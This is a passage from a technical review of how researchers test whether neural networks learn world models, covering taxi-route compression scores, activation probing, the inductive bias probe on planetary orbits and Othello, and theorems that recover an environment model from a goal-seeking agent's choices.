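Later results also suggest that compression is a poor guide to which of two models will handle detours better. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary training, the compression score was 0.65, and 85% of routes survived detours at 75% of moves. Another training method halved the compression score to 0.32, but 87% of routes survived. Their own method, which also trains the network to predict its next internal state, did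 best on both measures, with 0.71 and 95%.

### Looking inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model that Vafa and colleagues released. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many rides through it and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. With these directions, they could identify the taxi's location on new rides with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

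They then tested whether the model uses these directions. They picked two intersections, *X* and *T*, that are each one move from the same destination, but by different moves. With the taxi at *X*, they subtracted the direction for *X* from the activations at one layer and added the direction for *T*. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move correct from *T*. It never chose that move without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they used random intersections.

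The model also represents the streets, though the evidence for this is less complete. Given the model's activations during a ride and a possible next move, a set of linear probes identified the intersection that the move leads to in 89% of cases when tested at intersections they had not been trained on. The remaining 11% could be gaps in the model's map or failures of the probes.

This model takes illegal turns when signals for other intersections interfere with the signal for the current one. The directions for 4,516 intersections share a small part of the activation space, where 244 dimensions hold 90% of their variance, so many of them overlap. The current intersection's signal is normally much the strongest, but it weakens late in a ride when the destination is still far away. Another intersection's signal can then exceed it, or several together can lead to an illegal move. Training included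 almost no such situations. Positions after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go make up only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides, but 5.4% in rides like those used to draw the map, where they account for 57% of the illegal moves.

The mistakes would be more frequent if the overlaps were random, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, and confusing them often causes no mistake. Vafa and others had reported a related tendency in 2025, using a test called the inductive bias probe.

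Beckmann and colleagues also found that a model can fail the compression test even when its activations correctly represent the intersection. They inspected 146 pairs of routes that met at an intersection. The model's activations gave the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When they kept the routes the same and changed only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away.

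Adding the direction for the true intersection after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. In a harsher detour test, which forces the model to take its least likely legal moves, the share of successful rides rose from 63% to 72%. These gains support the explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

The original conclusion is therefore right about the random-walk model's outputs but wrong about its internals. Vafa and colleagues define recovering a world model as accepting exactly the legal sequences. The model fails by that definition, but its internal map may still be coherent. The original conclusion seems more accurate for the models trained on shortest paths. Only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17% in the noisy one passed the 90% accuracy test, while nearly all passed in the random-walk model. Editing the location worked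 in only about 30% of cases, compared with more than 80% in the random-walk model.

When predicting failures from a flaw in a representation, it helps to know whether the model lacks a map or has lost its place on it. The behavioural scores were a useful warning about the shortest-path models, but they could not distinguish these cases. The remedies also differ, because a model that loses its place on long rides may only need more long rides in its training data.

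### The 1% threshold

The compression score depends heavily on the probability at which a move counts as accepted. Vafa and colleagues varied it for the random-walk model, using smaller samples than in their main test:

| Minimum probability | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a very low threshold the model accepts almost everything, so it rarely treats two routes differently, but it also can't tell states apart. No threshold gives perfect scores, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model's map is incoherent at every threshold. But the scores are fairly good at 0.01%, so the measured size of the failure depends partly on which threshold is chosen.

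The scoring is also strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked every move in them after the other. The pair fails if a single move falls below the threshold. Continuations in Beckmann and colleagues' experiments often ran to about 80 moves, or about 2,400 checks per pair. If the checks were independent, a model that failed one in every 3,500 would pass only half of its pairs. A score of 0.50 may therefore reflect only rare disagreements.

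High scores can also mislead. Early in a smaller network's training, Beckmann and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.40 when fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets. The network continued both routes in similar wrong ways.

### When nobody has the true map

All these scores require knowing the correct automaton. Vafa says in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that the team chose taxi rides and Othello because it knew the true world model for both. Extensions to worlds with chance and hidden information mostly keep this requirement. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) treats two histories as equivalent if no agent with a given amount of memory could tell them apart within a given time. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a procedure that uses only a model's outputs to decide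 whether its probabilities are close to those of a known automaton that assigns a probability to each sequence.

The compression test doesn't require the full automaton, only pairs of histories known to be equivalent. Vafa and colleagues tried it on eight language models of the time, using puzzles about seating three people. Two sets of clues that leave the same seating arrangements possible should allow the same further clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating, but scored only 0.21 for compression.

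Checks of this kind can work without a known correct answer. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities agree with each other. For example, its probability that a flight will be late should equal the average of its probabilities of a delay in good and bad weather, weighted by the probability it gives each kind of weather. Of seven leading models, two were consistent to within about two percentage points on average. Within every model, large inconsistencies tended to go with inaccurate answers, but consistent probabilities can also be inaccurate.

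Researchers who build a world themselves can also ask a language model for the world's whole state. *Grid-Bench* (2026) describes a small grid world and a list of events and asks for the resulting state. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the exact state 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. That is a smaller drop than if each event carried an independent 5% risk of error, which would leave only about 4% of the answers right after 64. All six models also sometimes gave the right state for a long history after getting an earlier part of the same history wrong, so, as with the taxi model, an error at one point does not always make later answers wrong.

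## Planetary orbits: testing what a model falls back on in a new task

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton's law of gravity later explained the ellipses and also gave quantities that Kepler's geometry could not, such as how strongly the Sun pulls on a planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned Newton's law. The Manhattan tests compared the routes a model accepts with the legal ones, whereas this test gives a trained model a new task with very little data and examines what it predicts where the data don't settle the answer.

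### The inductive bias probe

A few examples never fully determine a rule, so any learner has to guess about inputs it has not seen. Its tendency to favor some guesses over others is its inductive bias. If a network has learned a world model, its guesses in a new task should depend only on the state of the world it models.

To test this, the researchers first propose a world model, which assigns a state φ(*x*) to every input *x*. They then create many small datasets, each with a different rule that determines the output from the state alone. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset *D*, which means training it a little further, and record its predictions *m*(*x*) on other inputs. Several rules can fit a small dataset, so these predictions have no single right answer, and the probe compares them with each other instead.

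With a finite number of states and outputs of 0 or 1, this gives two scores, averaged over datasets and pairs of inputs:

- R-IB, for respecting state, is the share of pairs in the same state that get the same prediction.
- D-IB, for distinguishing state, is 1 minus the share of pairs in different states that get the same prediction.

In the earlier example of the light and its button, the light is off after 0 or 2 presses and on after 1 or 3. Each dataset assigns one label to "off" and one to "on", but shows the labels only for 0 and 3 presses. One model predicts the other two labels from the state of the light. Another copies the label of the closest number of presses shown, so it gives 1 press the label of 0 presses, and 2 presses the label of 3. For simplicity, all four inputs count towards the scores.

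| Label for off, on | Predictions by the light (0, 1, 2, 3 presses) | Predictions by the closest number (0, 1, 2, 3 presses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The first model always gives 0 and 2 presses the same label, and 1 and 3 the same label, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is 0.5, which is ideal here because half of the datasets give both states the same label. The second model gives 0 and 2 presses the same label in only two of the four datasets, as it does 1 and 3, so its R-IB is 0.5. Among the pairs in different states, it always gives 0 and 1 the same label, and also 2 and 3, but gives each of the other two pairs the same label only half the time. These pairs agree 75% of the time on average, so its D-IB is 0.25.

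Both scores are needed because a model that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0, and a model that guesses at random has an ideal D-IB but a poor R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores they report so that 1 is perfect.

Orbits need a more general version, because two planets almost never have exactly the same state. It measures how well the prediction for one input predicts the one for another:

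*I*(*x*, *x*′) = −min over *h* of the average of ℓ(*h*(*m*(*x*)), *m*(*x*′))

The average runs over all the datasets, ℓ is a measure of error, and *h* comes from a class of functions chosen in advance. In the orbit experiment, *h* leaves its input unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference, so *I* is high when the fine-tuned copies give both inputs similar predictions. The researchers also calculate *I* for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. They group pairs of inputs by the oracle's *I* and average the network's *I* within each group. If the network extrapolates like the oracle, its average matches the oracle's value in every group.

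### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the bin numbers as symbols to a transformer with 109 million weights. The transformer learned to predict the next position, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

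To probe the network, the researchers fine-tuned it on 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The outputs were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine how an orbit continues. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The researchers also tested the network's predictions of force directly. By Newton's law, the force between a star and a planet is *F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance and *G* is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems. They applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for other systems.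 Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five leave out distance. An oracle given the true states yielded Newton's law every time, so the data were sufficient to find it.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each slice of the data, which goes further than the evidence. Each sample was 1,000 points chosen at random from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so the differences between the formulas more likely mean that no short formula fits those predictions well.

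### Positions on a line and Othello boards

The researchers also tested five types of network on Othello and on a simple world in which an agent moves along a line of up to five positions. LSTM and Mamba networks, unlike transformers, carry an internal state from one step to the next. The networks' top predictions were nearly all legal moves, but their probe scores were much weaker, as these examples show.

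| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer with no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Earlier training on millions of Othello games did not raise the transformer's R-IB, and it lowered the D-IB.

The networks more often gave two different boards the same prediction if both boards allowed the same next moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for other pairs of different boards. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, the wrong boards it produced often still had the right legal moves. This fits the original training, which required only the next move. But states that allow the same moves may also be similar in other ways, which could explain part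 of the pattern. On the five-position line, the three middle positions allow the same moves and are also close together.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on new questions about the Othello board, such as which colour has more discs. They report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between performance on these tasks and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and conclude that models with better probe scores adapt better. However, they leave out the signs of the correlations. Recalculating the correlations for accuracy from the published scores gives almost the same sizes, but all are negative, so networks with a higher ratio were less accurate.

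Much of this is due to one network, an RNN (an older type of network) with no earlier training. It guessed almost at random, which gave it a D-IB of 0.99 and a ratio of about 23, while the other nine networks had ratios below 5. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at about 0.5 to 0.8. Still, the transformer trained on Othello answered the question about colours correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, although its probe scores were no better, so it had learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

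### Can fine-tuning miss a representation?

The choice of synthetic tasks may explain why. In the Othello probe, each board gets a random label, so two boards that differ by one disc can have opposite labels. A network that represents the board square by square tends to make similar predictions for similar boards, which lowers its D-IB. The same representation makes it easy to count discs. Nanda and colleagues had found such a representation in a similar network, which used it to choose moves. The scores also depend on the amount of data. With 10 examples per dataset, the transformer scored 0.86 for R-IB and 0.36 for D-IB, but with 500 examples, it scored 0.58 for R-IB and 0.85 for D-IB.

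*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows more directly that fine-tuning can bypass a good representation. Park trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle that three of them form. The network never received coordinates, but its activations came to contain a recognisable world map. He then added 100 fictional cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them.

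After training on angles, the network could also answer other kinds of question about the new cities, but after training on distances it could answer only questions about distance. Adding distance questions to another task often made the results worse than using the other task alone. In those cases, a probe trained on the old cities placed the new ones nearly ten times further from their true locations. A network that had the fictional cities in its original training placed them as accurately as any others, so their location was not the problem. Park does not know why distance has this effect, and the networks were small. But anyone who had tested only with distances might have concluded that the network had no map. Auditors who fine-tune a model to bring out a concealed ability could likewise conclude, wrongly, that the model lacks it.

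### Is the force in the activations?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and argue that fine-tuning destroyed knowledge the network already had. With the weights fixed, a linear probe's force predictions on test systems outside the range of the training data had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw input. After fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05.

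Fine-tuning had changed the deeper layers most and made speed and distance harder to read from them. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow data, in which every star had the same mass. That could explain the poor force predictions in our solar system, which has only one star, but not the strange formulas, which Vafa and colleagues obtained with stars of many masses. Internò and colleagues' word "erased" is also too strong for speed and distance, whose best correlations with individual units fell by only about 0.15.

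The claim to have recovered Newton's law is weaker still. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's output contains the term 0.1/*r*², which isn't multiplied by the masses as it would be in Newton's law. The formula also has an extra sine term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. In the simplest candidate formula, the force grows with distance.

A high correlation may also follow from accurate prediction alone. Let *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₂ be a planet's previous, current and next positions, separated by a short time Δ*t*. Its acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass, is approximately

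(*x*₂ − 2*x*₁ + *x*₀) / Δ*t*²

This is a fixed weighted sum of the three positions. If the activations linearly encode the two known positions and a good prediction of the third, a linear probe can compute the acceleration from them, even if the network made its prediction by continuing an ellipse. To show that the network uses the force, researchers would have to change the represented force and check that the predicted orbit changes accordingly.

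Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova poorly. A linear probe for energy had an average error of 140%, which correctly indicated a problem. Fine-tuning the whole network cut the error to 18%, because the network learned the new task during the test.

Even when probes can read the state perfectly from a network, the network may have the wrong rule for how the state changes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested the two separately. In one simulation, they added noise to the correct rule of motion. Probes still recovered the current state perfectly, but predictions of later states got worse. They also tested TD-MPC2, a system that learns to control simulated devices, without the parts trained to predict rewards and choose actions. When a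 planner had to rely on the learned rule of motion alone, versions trained on images did much worse at swinging up a pendulum, although the complete system could do it.

### Training a network to compute the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network failed and tried to train one that succeeds. They traced part of the problem to the division of each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network starts with no information about which bins are neighbours, and in the version that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear fit from a bin's learned vector to its position explained only 86% of the variation. Without accurate positions, it is hard to compute distances and even harder to compute their inverse squares.

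Liu and colleagues therefore used continuous coordinates. They also added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from growing as the network continued an orbit. The remaining difference came from how many past positions the network could see:

| Past positions available | Variation in force that a linear probe explains | Variation in the ellipse's shape and orientation that a linear probe explains |
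|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

When the network is given a long history of positions, it seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. Two positions are too little information to fit an ellipse well, so a network given only those represents the force instead. The network with the longer history made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone does not favor Newton's force-based method.

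The correlation of 0.91 that Internò and colleagues found corresponds to about 83% of the variation. In the table, a linear probe finds more than that in a network that Liu and colleagues classify as Keplerian. The experiments used different data, so the comparison is rough. The short-history result is not a full recovery of Newton's law either, because every simulated star had the same mass and the evidence comes from probes.

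### Language models and new laws

Newton's law of gravitation appears many times in language models' training data, so they can state it. In a small experiment in 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether three models would use it without being told to. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 points in time. For ten of these, they also gave the strength of the gravitational force, labeled only as an "outcome", and they asked the models to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the masses were fixed and the models only had to find that the outcome was inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

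In more recent tests, researchers ask models to find a law. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) places language model agents in simulated worlds, some with unfamiliar physics. In one published example, the agent worked out that gravity in a two-dimensional world was inversely proportional to distance, not to its square, and wrote a correct formula. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested fourteen models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on real scientific data and on invented laws that the models could investigate by requesting new measurements. The models found some of the laws, but not reliably. These tests measure whether a model can discover a law when asked, but not whether it falls back on one unprompted.

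## Goal-seeking agents: recovering a world model from choices

The network in the orbit experiments predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, apparently without using Newton's law. Doing one task well therefore does not require an accurate model of the underlying process, but doing many tasks well may. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, its choices determine an approximate model of its environment. The paper also gives a procedure for computing that model without access to the agent's internals.

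### Environments, goals and failure rates

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. When it takes an action in some state, each possible next state has a fixed probability *P*. A world model here is a set of estimates of all these probabilities. It describes how the environment changes, whereas the board that probes find in Othello-GPT describes only the game's current state.

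The simplest goals require a state or action to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine several simple goals in a fixed order. A goal can also include alternatives, and the agent has to achieve only one of them. For instance, a maintenance robot may have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

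The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 54% of the time. If an agent keeps to the failure rate δ on every goal up to depth *n*, and never chooses at random, its choices determine an estimate *P̂* of each probability with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

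Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how anyone trained it.

### Either-or questions

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, and we want to find out what its choices imply about the probability *P* that a push opens it. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Turn left first. Then, in the next ten pushes, open the door at most three times.
- Turn right first. Then, in the next ten pushes, open the door more than three times.

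The robot can't influence how often the door opens, and it has unlimited time to close the door between pushes. Its only real decision is which way to turn, and that first move shows which alternative it is betting on. We can stop there without watching a single push. We then ask again with other numbers *k* in place of three. If *P* is really 0.3, these are the chances:

| *k* | Door opens at most *k* times | Door opens more than *k* times | Best first move |
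|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | right |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | right |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | right |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | left |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | left |

The best possible robot switches to "left" at *k* = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, but with a failure rate of δ, it can pick the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. At *k* = 2 the ratio is 0.62, so a robot with δ = 0.4 might already turn left, and we would estimate 0.2. A robot with δ = 0.1 could not turn left there, because the ratio would have to be at least 0.9.

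For the general proof, let *X* be the number of successes in *N* trials, and let *k*\* be the first *k* at which the agent bets on "at most *k*". Its choices at *k*\* − 1 and *k*\* imply that Pr(*X* ≤ *k*\*) and Pr(*X* ≥ *k*\*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), so *k*\* can't lie far out in either tail. A version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average, then shows that *k*\*/*N* is within √(*P*(1 − *P*)/(*N*(1 − δ))) of *P*. Each trial adds two steps to the goal, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the outcome. The opening turn adds one more, so *N* trials need a depth of *n* = 2*N* + 1. Substituting this into the bound gives the theorem.

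The proof therefore uses only about *N* goals for each transition (a state, an action and a possible next state), although the theorem assumes the agent is competent at all of them.

### How large the error can be

| Goal depth *n* | Failure rate δ | True probability *P* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.021 |
| 881 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
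| 50 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.319 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.100 |

At depth 50, the possible error for an event with a probability of 0.01 is twice the probability itself. A loose bound doesn't fully explain this error. Depth 50 allows 24 trials, and an event this rare has a 79% chance of never happening in them. Even the best possible agent would bet on "never", so its choices would look the same if the event were impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that agents of limited depth need not learn rare transitions. This matters for safety because the push that breaks the door may be a rare transition.

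The last two rows show that even an agent with a very high failure rate must have learned a lot about its environment, if that rate is no higher on deep enough goals.

### Agents that look one step ahead

At *n* = 1 the bound is infinite. Richens and colleagues show that one-step agents need no model, so the infinite bound is not a failure of the proof to detect one. An agent that only has to reach a goal state in the next step must know which action is most likely to get there, but not how likely. If pushing opens a door with probability 0.9 and pulling with probability 0.2, the agent should push, and it should also push if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. If every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. No procedure can therefore bound a transition probability from a one-step agent's choices alone.

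Goals with several steps are more informative because they let us vary the odds. In the door questions, we compare *P* with a series of thresholds we choose, rather than with the probability for another action.

### Random choices and hidden states

Many real agents choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases, but the errors are somewhat larger and the failure rate δ must be below one half. An agent that flips a coin between two exclusive alternatives always does at least half as well as the best agent, so at δ = 0.5 its choices may carry no information.

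Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough for deterministic agents. The original alternatives each cover many sequences, such as every way of opening the door at most three times in ten. The simpler questions offer a choice between two specific sequences, such as four successes in a row or nine failures in a row, and the error then shrinks roughly as (log *n*)/*n*.

Cifuentes points out that the result for hidden states is odd because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so an agent can achieve them by wandering at random until it reaches the right state, and it may never notice that it has succeeded. It still has to know *P* to make the right first move. If the goals are phrased in terms of what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world at all.

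### Experiments with agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the procedure still worked fairly well. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with a maximum depth setting of 10 to 0.034 at 50 and 0.031 at 200, and then stopped improving. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error stayed above 0.15 at every setting.

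These limits probably come from what the agents themselves had learned. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent tries each combination about 100 times. If the true probability of an outcome is 0.2, an estimate from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the procedure's error.

However, each agent was built from an explicit table of estimated probabilities and a planner that used it. The experiment shows that choices can reveal a model an agent is known to have, even when the agent is unreliable. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

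### Certifying one transition at a time

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a uniform failure rate over all goals is unrealistic. It proves that a deterministic agent whose action depends only on the goal and the current state cannot keep a uniform failure rate below 1 at unlimited depth unless it is optimal. If such an agent is 95% as likely as the best agent to achieve some goal, then it is at most 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%, as likely as the best agent to achieve that goal 45 times in a row. With enough repetitions, it will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1.

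This doesn't contradict the theorem, which fixes a maximum depth. Richens and colleagues also remark that for any δ below 1, the model becomes arbitrarily accurate as *n* grows, but an imperfect agent of this class can't hold δ fixed while *n* grows.

Lu and colleagues therefore examine transitions separately. Their questions offer exactly *r* successes in *N* trials or exactly *r* + 1. If a perfect agent prefers *r*, then *P* is at most (*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1), and otherwise it is at least that. For an agent with a failure rate δ below 0.5 on these questions, the error is at most

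1 / (2(*N* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ)

With *N* = 50, δ = 0.1 and *P* = 0.5, the new bound is about 0.044, compared with 0.106 above. Part of the gap comes from counting differently. Lu and colleagues' *N* is the number of trials, and 50 trials correspond to a depth of 101, where the bound of Richens and colleagues is 0.075. The second term in the new bound doesn't shrink as *N* grows, so for this δ and *P* the older bound is smaller beyond about 240 trials. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the new bound at 50 trials is 0.013, which is larger than the probability itself.

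The bound applies only to transitions that the algorithm certifies. The algorithm takes the true probability as an input, computes the range of values consistent with the agent's choices, and certifies the transition if the true probability lies in that range. The estimate also lies in that range, so a certified estimate must be close to the true probability.

This is useful where the auditor knows the environment, for example in a simulator, and wants to know where the agent's behaviour is consistent with it. In an unknown environment, the auditor can still estimate every transition from the agent's choices, but can't tell which estimates to trust. Lu and colleagues suggest using logged data or separate measurements in place of the true probability. They acknowledge that the method doesn't cover completely unknown environments without further assumptions, and hope to develop a criterion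 based on behaviour alone.

In the main experiment, again with 20 states and 5 actions, the algorithm certified 34.2% of the tested transitions at δ = 0.10 and *N* = 50, but only 3.2% at δ = 0.01 and *N* = 400. The certified estimates were necessarily much more accurate than the rest, because the algorithm selected them by comparing them with the true values. Results from an Atari-based environment with 100 states are harder to reconcile with the theory. At δ = 0.01, the reported mean error rises from 0.028 at *N* = 10 to 0.053 at *N* = 100, although the bound at *N* = 100 is 0.008. Perhaps the reported mean includes uncertified transitions.

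Lu and colleagues demonstrated a possible use of certification in a maze of 625 cells. They put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it kept walking into walls and getting stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper.

### From an inaccurate model to a limit on ability

If broad competence implies an accurate model, an agent without one can't be broadly competent. We can rearrange the theorem to see how strong this limit is. Suppose an agent's training data are too sparse for anyone to estimate *P* to within ε. The agent then can't be sure of keeping to the failure rate δ beyond a depth of

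*n* = 1 + 2*P*(1 − *P*) / (ε²(1 − δ))

With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is just under 15 steps for ε = 0.2 and about 56 for ε = 0.1. If the agent could do better, we could use its choices to compute a better estimate than the data allow.

Richens and colleagues conclude that training a generally capable agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. If nobody can learn how a domain works in advance, no agent can be guaranteed to achieve long-range goals in it. The agent will have to learn while acting, only as fast as the environment allows. The paper doesn't calculate capability limits for any real system, leaving that to future work.

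The argument seems right, but it constrains agents less than it may appear to, because it concerns the worst case over a set of goals that includes bets on every transition. An agent that is wrong about one door will lose bets about that door, but it may do very well at everything anyone wants from it. The agents in the first experiment failed completely at some goals and still had a low average failure rate. Lu and colleagues similarly point out that an error matters a great deal at a bottleneck, which every route to the goal passes through, and hardly at all where no route passes.

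The limit also does not apply directly to a map that an auditor has found inside a network, because the ε in the formula is the error in the best estimate available from all the agent's choices. If a probe finds a map with an error of 0.2, the agent may have a second, better source of the same information, as Othello-GPT seems to have a second way of finding legal moves. The auditor would first have to show that the agent's choices depend only on that map.

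An accurate model doesn't guarantee competence either, because the agent also has to plan with it. Accuracy shows only that any failures are not due to ignorance of the environment.

### Does the network contain the model?

Richens and colleagues say that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, because its choices are a function of its activations. This is true only in a weak sense, because the estimate of *P* comes from comparing the agent's choices on many different goals, whereas a network computes its activations for one goal at a time. For example, an agent could look up its first move in a table with one row for each *k*. We can work out *P* from the row where "right" changes to "left", but no row contains *P*, and the agent never uses it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model requires a simple function that reads the model from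 the activations, and later computation that depends on the model. The theorem doesn't guarantee either of these. Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The procedure may also return wrong probabilities for an agent that has an accurate model but plans badly, even where a probe would have found the right ones. It is hard to tell bad planning from false beliefs from choices alone. If we assume that the agent does nearly the best it can *by its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Lu and colleagues show that any model that makes a failing agent look competent must differ from the real environment in at least one transition.

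Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, come closer to examining a network. They study agents trained without an explicit model, which learn to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. These predictions, called Q-values, satisfy

*Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) = Σ *P*(*s*′) · [*r*(*s*′, *g*) + γ*V*(*s*′, *g*)]

The sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. For a goal *g*, *r* is the immediate reward, *V* is the value of continuing from *s*′, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Training normally finds *Q* from experience of the environment. Letcher and colleagues take a trained network's *Q* as given and solve for *P* instead.

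Each goal supplies one equation, and one is often too few. In a maze, two cells at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the equation for reaching the exit doesn't determine which of them an action leads to. If outcomes are random, a unique solution generally requires as many goals as there are states, but if they are deterministic, one goal with a suitably varied reward is enough.

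The method worked well even with fewer goals than the theory for continuous environments requires. One network learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. Its Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model of the arm's motion had an error of 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. The new policies were nearly optimal at tasks the original agent had never practised, such as bringing the joints to a given speed. So a network's outputs can contain enough information for abilities the agent has never shown, although here the researchers did additional training to turn that information into an ability.

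An extracted model's accuracy may come partly from the network and partly from the extraction procedure. When Letcher and colleagues varied the network's size, better agents yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. This is good evidence that the information comes from the network. They also trained two agents to drive a simulated car up a hill, one with goals for position and one with goals for speed. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had learned nearly the same model, but some of the errors the two models share may come from the extraction procedure.

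Even here, the method uses the network's outputs rather than its activations, so it doesn't locate the world model inside the network. It also works only for agents that compute Q-values.

### Small environments and real ones

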